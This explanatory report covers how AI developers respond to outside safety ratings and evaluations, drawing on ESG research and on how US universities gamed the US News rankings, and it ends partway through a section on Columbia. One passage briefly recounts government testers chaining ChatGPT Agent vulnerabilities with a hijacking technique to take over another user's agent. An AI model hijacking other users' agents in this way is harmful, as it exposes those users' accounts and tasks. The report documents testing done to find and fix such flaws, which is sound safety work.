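# How AI Developers Respond to Third-Party Ethics and Safety Ratings

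## What are AI safety ratings, and how can a rated company respond?

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that an outside body (the rater) gives to an AI developer or one of its models. Most raters are nonprofit organisations and university groups. No developer needs a passing grade to release a model, so a rating can affect a developer only by influencing the people who read it, such as customers, staff, investors and legislators. Ratings of universities, bonds and corporate conduct are much older, and most of the theory about how rated organisations behave comes from studies of these older ratings.

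Some raters are also assessors, which are outside organisations that test a model or audit a company. An assessor may publish a grade or only describe what it found.

### Kinds of outside assessment

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies with highly capable models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence about the companies and asks a panel of outside experts to grade them. The evidence ranges from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

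Transparency indices measure only what a company discloses, so a developer can score higher by fully describing a weak practice than by keeping a strong one secret. The average score on one such index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fell to 40 out of 100 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025).

Some raters read only a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Researchers have assessed companies' promises to governments in much the same way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence up to December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The researchers acknowledged that, because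 they used only what the companies had published, companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish".

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone with access to a model can run, and it scores the model without assessing the company's conduct. Stanford's HELM Safety, for example, covers robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. FLI gives its graders results from HELM Safety and three other benchmark sources, but regards good results as a minimum because benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot.

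Consumer ratings are more like product reviews. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute that rates chatbots by their risk to children. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rated OpenAI's chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts and ran the same tests before and after OpenAI launched its settings for teenagers in August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It did refuse explicit sexual role-play. Earlier in 2026, the institute had rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk, and both xAI's Grok and the AI features in Google Search unacceptable. The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, but it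 says that it alone controls what it publishes.

Ranking Digital Rights comes closest to a general ethics rating. It scores companies on how their policies affect users' privacy, freedom of expression and access to information. Its index of large technology platforms (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025) examined more than 300 aspects of company policy and covered 14 companies, by the count of the digital-rights group Access Now. The latest edition covers 12 telecommunications companies instead (Ranking Digital Rights, *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps*, 2026), so the most recent scores for the big technology platforms date from April 2025.

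Some assessments don't include grades. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares developers' safety frameworks element by element without ranking them. Technical testing before a release usually produces no grade either. The assessor gets access to a model, tries to draw out something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and reports what happened. This gives readers more detail than a grade would, but no easy way to compare companies. Raters can later use this work to assign grades. FLI has one indicator for outside testing before release and another for independent review of a developer's own safety tests, and OpenAI's lead in that part of the 2026 index rests partly on its varied use of external testers.

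### How the Future of Life Institute makes a grade

FLI's Summer 2026 edition, published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (six indicators)
- current harms (nine)
- safety frameworks (four)
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (four)
- governance and accountability (four)
- information sharing (ten)

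FLI's staff first collect evidence on each indicator. Most of it is public: technical documents released with models, research papers, company policies, benchmark results, and news reports. To fill the gaps, FLI emailed a survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026, and five replied. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions were about whistleblowing policy. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it, sorted into grading sheets, to seven reviewers. Some reviewers are professors of machine learning, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the others are specialists in governance.

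Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so reviewers grading current harms may disagree about whether a company's military contracts outweigh its benchmark results.

FLI then converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus raises or lowers the number by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

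| Company | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's domain grades, in the order of the list above, were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converted to numbers, they average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, presumably because FLI averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. FLI also seems to round the overall scores down, since Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though 2.66 is much nearer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its drop from C+ in the previous edition could reflect a very small change.

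Because FLI averages by domain, each domain makes up a sixth of the total regardless of how many indicators it has. An indicator in existential safety therefore counts, on average, two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. A company can't estimate the effect of a single change more precisely than that, because the reviewers choose their own weights and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. The reviewers' discretion makes the index harder to game, but it also makes grades harder for outsiders to check.

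A larger weakness is that FLI cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also admits that, from outside, it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

### Scoring safety frameworks criterion by criterion

Some raters leave much less to a reviewer's discretion. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, a research nonprofit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governing the process. Each criterion is scored from 0% (not mentioned in the framework) to 100%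 (the highest possible standard). A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" doing it. The researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for all 780 scores.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Part of the reason is that the criteria cover practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

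The scores measured only the text of each company's framework. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers normally report them. A company could also commit to outside audits and choose a weak auditor without lowering its score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as a conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

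Raters also borrow from one another. FLI takes the indicators for its safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI, but its own panel assigns the grades. The results differ slightly, with SaferAI scoring Meta a point above Google DeepMind and FLI giving Meta a C- and Google DeepMind a C in that domain.

### Five responses to a rating

The usual starting point for thinking about such responses is a 1991 article by the management scholar Christine Oliver. She argued that organisations have more choice in how they respond to the expectations of governments, professions and the public than earlier theorists, who stressed conformity, had suggested. She listed five strategies: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. According to a summary of her argument in Mind and Market (2022), a blog on organisation theory, organisations give in more readily when they expect to gain from it,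 and resist more when different groups want conflicting things from them.

For an AI developer facing a rater, the options come down to these:

- **Improve.** The company changes the practice that the rater measures, for instance by giving outside testers access before a release. This is Oliver's acquiescence.
- **Game.** The company raises its score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Oliver treats this sort of concealment as a form of avoidance.
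- **Contest.** The company disputes the rating's method, facts or author, with anything from a factual correction to legal pressure. In Oliver's terms this is defiance.
- **Exit.** The company stops supplying information or access. The rater may carry on regardless, as FLI did when xAI left its 2026 survey unanswered.
- **Ignore.** The company does nothing about the rating, which Oliver would also class as defiance, of a quieter sort.

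In this scheme, compromise means improving on some criteria but not others. Manipulation means gaining influence over whoever sets the standard, and a company that pays its own rater is well placed to do that.

OpenAI's reply to Common Sense Media is an example of contesting a rating. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company said the testers had checked many parental alerts before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A retest could settle that factual claim. OpenAI also said that it had deliberately let teenagers leave Study Mode during hours their parents had set aside for study. This second dispute is about what the feature should do, so a retest can't resolve it.

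The best evidence on how often companies choose each response comes from research on ESG ratings, which score firms on environmental, social and governance conduct. In *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, Clementino and Perkins (2020) interviewed companies operating in Italy and sorted their reactions into four types, based on whether and how they conformed or resisted. The most common reaction, according to The Fifth Estate's *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*, was to publish more information in a format that suited the raters, while fewer companies changed their policies or practices. The sample consisted mostly of Italian utilities, so the proportions may not apply to AI developers. Still, the pattern makes sense wherever disclosing information is easier than changing practices.

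Companies also mix their responses. Slager and Gond's *The Politics of Reactivity* (2022) drew on interviews with 75 managers at 60 multinationals and identified four habits. Managers complained about the workload. They contested the method, or the industry category in which the rater had placed their company. They cherry-picked, which Slager and Gond describe elsewhere as answering only some ratings or some parts of a rating. And some used ratings to push for internal reforms they already wanted, as an AI developer's safety team might use a D grade to argue for a larger budget. The same manager often did several of these at once. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026), a study of 13 listed German companies, also identifies four types, including "Passive Receivers" and "Selective Engagers". These studies provide little evidence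 about the worst performers, because Slager and Gond's sample included no companies that the rating agencies regarded as laggards, whereas three of FLI's nine companies have an F.

### Reactivity and Goodhart's law

Social scientists use the term "reactivity" for the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because they are being measured. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder applied the idea to public rankings in 2007 and named two mechanisms behind it. One is commensuration, the conversion of unlike things into a single scale. When whistleblower protection and watermarking count towards the same score, a manager can trade one off against the other. The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If safety researchers prefer to work for the top-rated developer, that developer will end up with the better safety team and will deserve its high rating the following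 year, even if it didn't at first.

Reactivity can be good or bad, and raters who hope to improve an industry rely on it. But under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target. American nursing homes are an example. Staff numbers are a reasonable sign of good care as long as homes hire people to care for residents. When high ratings came to depend on staffing, homes reported more staff, but a 2019 study that Slager and Gond cite found no accompanying improvement in care.

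Something similar happens with ESG scores. *ESG Ratings Management* (2024) found that when one leading rater put more emphasis on certain criteria, companies' reported performance on those criteria rose within the same month. Companies seldom change how they operate that quickly, and the paper found no evidence that the reported gains predicted such changes.

A rated company may still make real improvements. Chatterji and Toffel argue that a poor rating shames a firm into raising its score, especially where improvement is inexpensive. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents its advice to each company as a way to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". That is fair for some recommendations, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, which Z.ai could do within weeks. But FLI also advises xAI to build a substantial safety team and Anthropic to reverse its retreat from a commitment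 to pause development, both of which would take more than modest effort.

### Who might act on a rating

A grade can hurt a company only if someone the company depends on reads it and acts on it. Clementino and Perkins found that responses to ESG ratings depended on whether managers believed a good score would bring material benefits and fit their strategy. The same-month jumps reported in *ESG Ratings Management* were larger at firms whose institutional investors and customers cared about ESG. Outside attention therefore strengthens the incentive to respond, but part of the resulting response is cosmetic.

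Customers are one audience for AI ratings. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends FLI's grades to business readers as a benchmark of a vendor's governance but warns against treating them as a product ranking. CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* passed an earlier Common Sense rating on to school boards, which have a say in which software schools use. A developer that sells to schools has to take such a rating seriously, though one that sells coding tools to banks can probably ignore it.

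Staff and investors have more general leverage. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They also suggest that investors could use framework scores to judge exposure to AI risks. Investors do pay attention to older social-responsibility ratings. Slager and Gond cite survey evidence that investors who may take these ratings into account manage about $30 trillion. Investors' use of AI safety scores is so far mostly a possibility.

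Legislators can make a rater's criterion a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for a safety framework. A regulator could use framework scores to see where these documents lack detail. But the fines give companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording, which SaferAI marks down.

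## Do AI developers change their practices when they are rated?

A rating could lead a developer to disclose more, write new policies, or change a model or its release plans. The evidence is strongest for disclosure, because researchers have seen companies publish information that a rater asked for. Developers have also written new safety policies, but often when laws requiring them were about to take effect. Documented changes to models are rare, and the best-described ones followed technical tests by government institutes, which gave no grade.

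### Disclosure

The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since October 2023. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each by publishing a particular piece of information. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the resources used to build a model (such as training data, labour and computing power), 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

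For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information on ten companies, whose scores averaged 37. For the May 2024 edition, they kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one themselves. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others only clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

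This is good evidence that a rater can change what companies disclose, since the companies wrote these reports for the index and some set up internal procedures to prepare them. But the index may not have caused the whole 21-point rise, because the set of companies had changed and some companies may have pointed to public information that the researchers had missed the year before. The researchers credited the index only "in tandem with other interventions".

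The average then fell to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies. Mistral had lost 37 points since 2024, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. But IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16 to 72.

The fall in the average overstates the industry's retreat. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, about a third of the overall drop. Most of the rest came from changes in the companies covered, including the addition in 2025 of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

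Even for those nine companies, the two scores measure different things. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged for 2025, adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. They made several stricter. A developer could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few indicators became easier, for instance by covering only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Fewer companies supplied their own reports, too, which tends to lower scores because the researchers then have to rely on public information. A company could therefore have behaved the same way in both years and still lost points.

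Comparing a company's answers to the same question avoids much of this problem. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that described the categories of risk it had considered, but published none for Llama 4. Mistral's case is a little different because the index scores one flagship model per company, and Mistral's flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

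*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), by a different group of researchers, found a similar decline without relying on the index. It examined 186 reports that developers had published when releasing models. Reporting on social impacts was sparse, and it was declining in areas such as environmental impact.

Developers have strong reasons to withhold some of this information. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and many regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Google told the index's researchers that figures on training compute could give competitors an idea of its methods and, combined with other details, help people reverse-engineer its models. Gaining a few points on a transparency index is unlikely to outweigh these concerns.

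Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a very high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. That is far below IBM and well above xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because these companies have similar businesses and legal worries and might have scored similarly even if none of them had cared about the index. Meta, for example, was willing to lose almost half its points.

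The top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues count these scores as evidence that an index can improve companies' behaviour. The index does seem to have influenced IBM's answers, since almost all of them followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has its own reasons to ask about training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. The index probably influenced how IBM disclosed information, while its customers gave it a commercial reason to disclose it.

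The index's effect is easier to see in what companies disclose about protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say this was partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, so the figures aren't a strict before-and-after comparison. We also can't tell from them whether any company improved its security.

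### New safety policies

Developers have published many more safety frameworks in recent years. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with one. Raters grade these frameworks and recommend changes to them, so their ratings may have contributed to the increase.

The timing suggests that law mattered more than ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice lists as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues cite this as evidence of the code's influence.

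A longer framework may not restrict a developer much. FLI found that the new versions had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. An update can also loosen a restriction, as when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. The number of new or updated frameworks is therefore a poor measure of whether developers have become more cautious.

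### Responses to specific safety findings

A company's engineers can't tell from a low grade for "current harms" what they need to fix. A report that a particular model helps users plan a cyberattack is much more specific, so it should be easier to act on.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler of Harvard's Belfer Center looked at how often companies act. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

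Most of these findings did not call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them down in two steps. First they selected 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Using the companies' own standards makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as unimportant. Then they kept the 179 findings that met the criteria they had set in advance for significant risk.

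For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

Governments did little more. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

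The 86% figure may include hazards that companies addressed. A developer would count as not having responded if it retrained its model and announced only "general safety improvements", or if it fixed the problem without saying anything, perhaps to avoid describing the flaw to attackers. Confidentiality can also keep a fix out of the public record. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes arrangements in which evaluators can publish independently only after the company has reviewed, and possibly redacted, their work.

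The use of published findings probably also raises the figure. If a developer fixes a hazard before release, the evaluator may never publish a report about it, so published findings likely overrepresent unsolved problems. Companies also had only about three months to respond to the most recent findings before the study came out.

Even so, it seems unlikely that companies quietly fixed most of the 154. Once a hazard is public, a company that has dealt with it has a good reason to say so, because customers may otherwise assume that it is still there. Some of the 25 documented responses may also not have solved the problem, since a company can announce a safeguard that works badly. The figures do show that an outsider can confirm a response in about one case in seven. In the rest, the outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, decided that it was harmless or did nothing.

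In some well-documented cases, companies have acted on outside tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government institute, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first considered them "useless" to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises the company's account.

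OpenAI also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from May to August 2025 to test and improve the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave the institute prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, and testing ran weekly so that OpenAI could make changes along the way. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. UK AISI has pointed readers to both companies' descriptions of how they work with the two institutes to find and fix weaknesses.

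These cases are compatible with the Belfer Center's results, because OpenAI publicly credited the institutes as an exception to the usual pattern, in which companies credit nobody. They suggest that it helps when testers have access that outsiders lack, take their findings to people who can act on them, and report a narrow problem, such as the hijacking flaw, which could be fixed in a day. Accepting a finding that a model should not go on sale would cost a developer much more. The details also come largely from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and the company had a strong incentive to choose examples that reflected well on it.

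### What happened after poor environmental ratings

Environmental ratings allow a better test of whether a bad grade improves a firm's conduct, because raters have covered hundreds of firms and regulators collect pollution figures independently of the raters.

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms with environmental ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that helped investors choose "socially responsible" companies. The study used KLD's expansion to previously unrated firms, the timing of which was unrelated to anything those firms had recently done. This made it easier to separate the effect of a rating from whatever had led the agency to take an interest in a firm. Firms with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did.

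Chatterji and Toffel expected the effect to be strongest where a firm could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel) found that KLD's "concerns", its negative marks, summarised firms' past environmental performance fairly well. Firms with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more. This is consistent with Chatterji and Toffel's result, because a heavy polluter can improve faster than its peers and still pollute more. KLD's "strengths", its positive marks, did not accurately predict pollution.

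The Transparency Index has a similar pattern, though in a very small sample. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, those that scored lowest in 2023 have gained the most since.

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | -13 |
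| Meta | 54 | 31 | -23 |

Amazon and AI21 Labs may have disclosed more partly because their low scores embarrassed them, but their scores could also have risen for other reasons. A company that starts at 12 has far more room to rise than to fall, and unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the middle anyway. The indicators changed, and both companies sell mainly to businesses, which have their own reasons to want this information. Embarrassment also can't explain why the early leaders, in the bottom half of the table, lost ground.

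Good ratings may lead some firms to do worse. A later study of KLD's ratings, described in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), reported that firms with favourable ratings in the early 1990s went on to perform worse. In a sample of 379 firms, charitable giving fell by about 25% immediately after high marks for philanthropy, according to the researchers' business school (BYU Marriott, 2022). The researchers connect this to the period, when corporate philanthropy was more controversial and a firm might not have wanted a reputation for it. A high safety grade is probably less awkward for an AI developer today, though one whose investors worry about slow releases might prefer not to advertise it.

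The conditions in Chatterji and Toffel's study hold only partly for AI developers. Developers can make many cheap improvements, such as borrowing the best provisions from rivals' safety frameworks. But delaying a profitable model is expensive, and the gain from a better grade is uncertain.

AI raters also depend much more on company disclosures than pollution regulators do. Regulators can record a fall in a factory's emissions whether or not its owner reports it, but AI raters have no comparable measure. A poorly rated developer is therefore likely to respond first by disclosing more and publishing new documents, and it may do nothing further.

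### Separating a rating's effect from other causes

The Transparency Index predicts that its next average score will rise, mainly because of the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking its rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2025 index deliberately aligned its indicators with the EU's template for this summary, so a company could gain points just by obeying the law.

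Ratings can also influence laws. Wan and colleagues say that lawmakers drew on the 2023 index when they wrote the AI Act's transparency requirements, and one of the index's leaders later helped write the EU's code of practice. If a rater identifies a gap and a legislature then makes companies fill it, both deserve some credit. Treating the effects of the rating and the law as independent would give the rater too little.

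Rivals also make it harder to tell whether a rating changed a developer's practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the index's 100 indicators in 2025. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but companies that compete for the same customers and staff can easily copy one another without an agreement. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied this indirect effect in environmental ratings by looking at both a firm's own rating and the share of its peers that were rated. If firms react to their peers' ratings, then ratings can affect even the unrated firms used for comparison.

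There are hardly any unrated AI firms to compare with the rated ones. FLI grades nine companies, including nearly all of the best-known developers, whereas Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred. With so few companies, and new laws and products arriving between editions, no statistical method is likely to isolate a modest effect of the ratings.

Raters could gather more detailed evidence by looking for improvements on criteria that they reward but that no law requires and few customers ask about. They could also record when they first told a company about a problem and check whether it had already planned a fix. The best evidence would be a company's own statement that it made a change because of a particular rating or finding, which is close to the standard the Belfer Center researchers used. This standard misses fixes that companies don't announce, but without such a statement an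 outsider can rarely tell which of several pressures made a company act.

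## How did universities manipulate the US News rankings?

U.S. News & World Report, an American news magazine that now mainly publishes rankings, has ranked American universities since 1983. Universities can influence their rank because they compile most of the data themselves, and they have a strong reason to do so because a high rank brings them students and money. Their methods have ranged from hiring more teachers to inventing test scores.

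### How US News calculated a score

US News has changed its formula many times. The weights below are for the 2022 edition, published in September 2021, which ranked Columbia University second. They come from *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022) by Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention rates | 35% |
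| Reputation among other universities | 20% |
| Spending per student | 10% |
| Class size | 8% |
| Faculty pay | 7% |
| Entrants' test scores | 5% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% |
| Student-faculty ratio | 1% |
| Share of faculty who work full time | 1% |
| Other inputs, including alumni giving | 5% |

The reputation score came from a survey in which presidents, provosts and admissions deans rated other universities. The other 80% of a university's total score came from figures it collected about itself. Universities filed some figures with the federal government and sent others only to US News. The National Opinion Research Center once reviewed the method and found no defensible basis for the weights, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. News & World Report Best Colleges Ranking*.

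US News put the inputs on a common scale before applying the weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scale runs from 0 to 100 and that a university scores 60 on everything. If it raises its class-size score to 85, it gains 25 × 0.08 = 2 points. To gain 2 points from reputation, it would have to raise its survey score from 60 to 70, which means changing the minds of administrators across the country. Class size is much easier to change. Classes with fewer than 20 students earned the most credit, so the university could cap its 20-student seminars at 19.

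A small gain in score can also look like a large gain in rank because US News skips ranks after ties. *Understanding Ranking Volatility* (Rudawsky, 2026) found that these gaps greatly exaggerate movement from year to year. When Columbia tied for second place with Harvard and MIT, the next university ranked fifth, even though only two distinct scores were higher than its own.

Universities could work out which changes would raise their rank. *Modeling and Simulating U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (AlQatami, 2021), a student thesis at Macalester College, rebuilt enough of the formula to predict the ranks of the top 40 institutions to within about four places. It then identified the five inputs with the most potential to raise Macalester's rank, including alumni giving and the share of classes with fewer than 20 students. US News kept some details secret, such as the exact credit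 for each range of class sizes, but universities could still tell that smaller classes would score better.

### Tactics, from legal to fraudulent

The simplest tactic is to spend money on whatever US News counts. This is legal and may help students, as when a university hires lecturers to teach smaller classes. But Thaddeus describes a hypothetical university with 90 classes of five students and ten classes of 500. It could truthfully report that 90% of its classes were small, even though more than 90% of class places would be in the large lectures. Similarly, the measure of faculty pay covered only tenured and tenure-track professors, so a university could gain by paying them generously and its many other lecturers poorly.

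Universities can also move weaker students into groups that US News leaves out. For years US News counted only the test scores of full-time law students, and some law schools steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. US News began counting part-time students in 2009. Schools could still admit weaker students as second-year transfers, whose entrance scores US News didn't count.

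The undergraduate ranking also leaves transfer students out of graduation rates. At Columbia, transfers made up more than 30% of new undergraduates in autumn 2020. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Thaddeus calculated that including transfers would lower Columbia's overall rate to 92% and move it from 6th to 26th on that measure. Columbia broke no rule by leaving them out, and Thaddeus could not prove that it had admitted them with the ranking in mind. He found that Columbia generally offered transfers less financial aid.

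Some law schools briefly hired their own unemployed graduates so that they would have jobs on the date when the school had to count employed graduates. The figures reported to US News were literally true, but applicants could easily take them as a sign that employers wanted the school's graduates. US News and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counts the same as one in a law firm. The sociologist Michael Sauder was not optimistic that this would end the practice, saying "It's a continual game" in an interview for an article that GSRA (2016), a British website, reposted.

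Reclassifying staff, students or costs is harder to judge, because the rules are often vague. Columbia told the government it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, plus $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government report. Both versions had the same total. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had counted much of its medical care as teaching, which helped its score for spending per student. Columbia could argue that medical students learn by watching doctors treat patients, but its clinical staff handled over 3,500 visits a year for each medical student. New York University, which also has a large medical centre, reported the two costs separately.

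Reclassification can also become widespread. The guidelines for the student-faculty ratio require universities to include most graduate students, but all ten of the top universities seem to have left them out, which made universities that followed the guidelines look worse by comparison.

At the far end is false reporting, where a university gives US News a figure that it knows to be wrong.

### How the ranking changed law schools

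Wendy Espeland and Sauder studied these pressures inside law schools, first in *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) and later in their book *Engines of Anxiety*, which draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. US News ranks law schools with a separate formula, in which two reputation surveys then made up 40% of the score. The rest included entrants' test scores and graduates' employment.

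The ranking changed how law schools spent money. Schools offered larger scholarships to applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which left less for applicants in financial need. They also paid for glossy brochures to send to professors at other law schools, who would soon fill in the reputation survey.

Admissions staff described giving the LSAT more weight than they thought it deserved and turning down people they would otherwise have wanted. Careers offices spent time tracking down graduates to confirm that they had jobs, which left less time to help current students find work. Some schools encouraged professors to take leave in spring because US News counted faculty in the autumn.

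Many of the deans thought the ranking was a poor measure of a law school. They still worked to raise their rank because applicants, employers, alumni and university presidents paid attention to it. A fall could drive away strong applicants, which would lower the school's test scores and then its rank again. A dean could also lose their job over a fall. Because one school can rise only if another falls, a school whose dean refused to work on its rank could drop while rivals worked on their numbers.

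Interviews are good evidence of why administrators acted as they did, but weaker evidence of how common each tactic was, because people may be more willing to describe a rival's tricks than their own. Deans may also blame US News for unpopular budget decisions to make them easier to defend.

### Columbia

Columbia entered the ranking in 18th place in 1988. When it reached second, Thaddeus wondered how it had risen so far and compared the figures Columbia had sent to US News with information it had released elsewhere.

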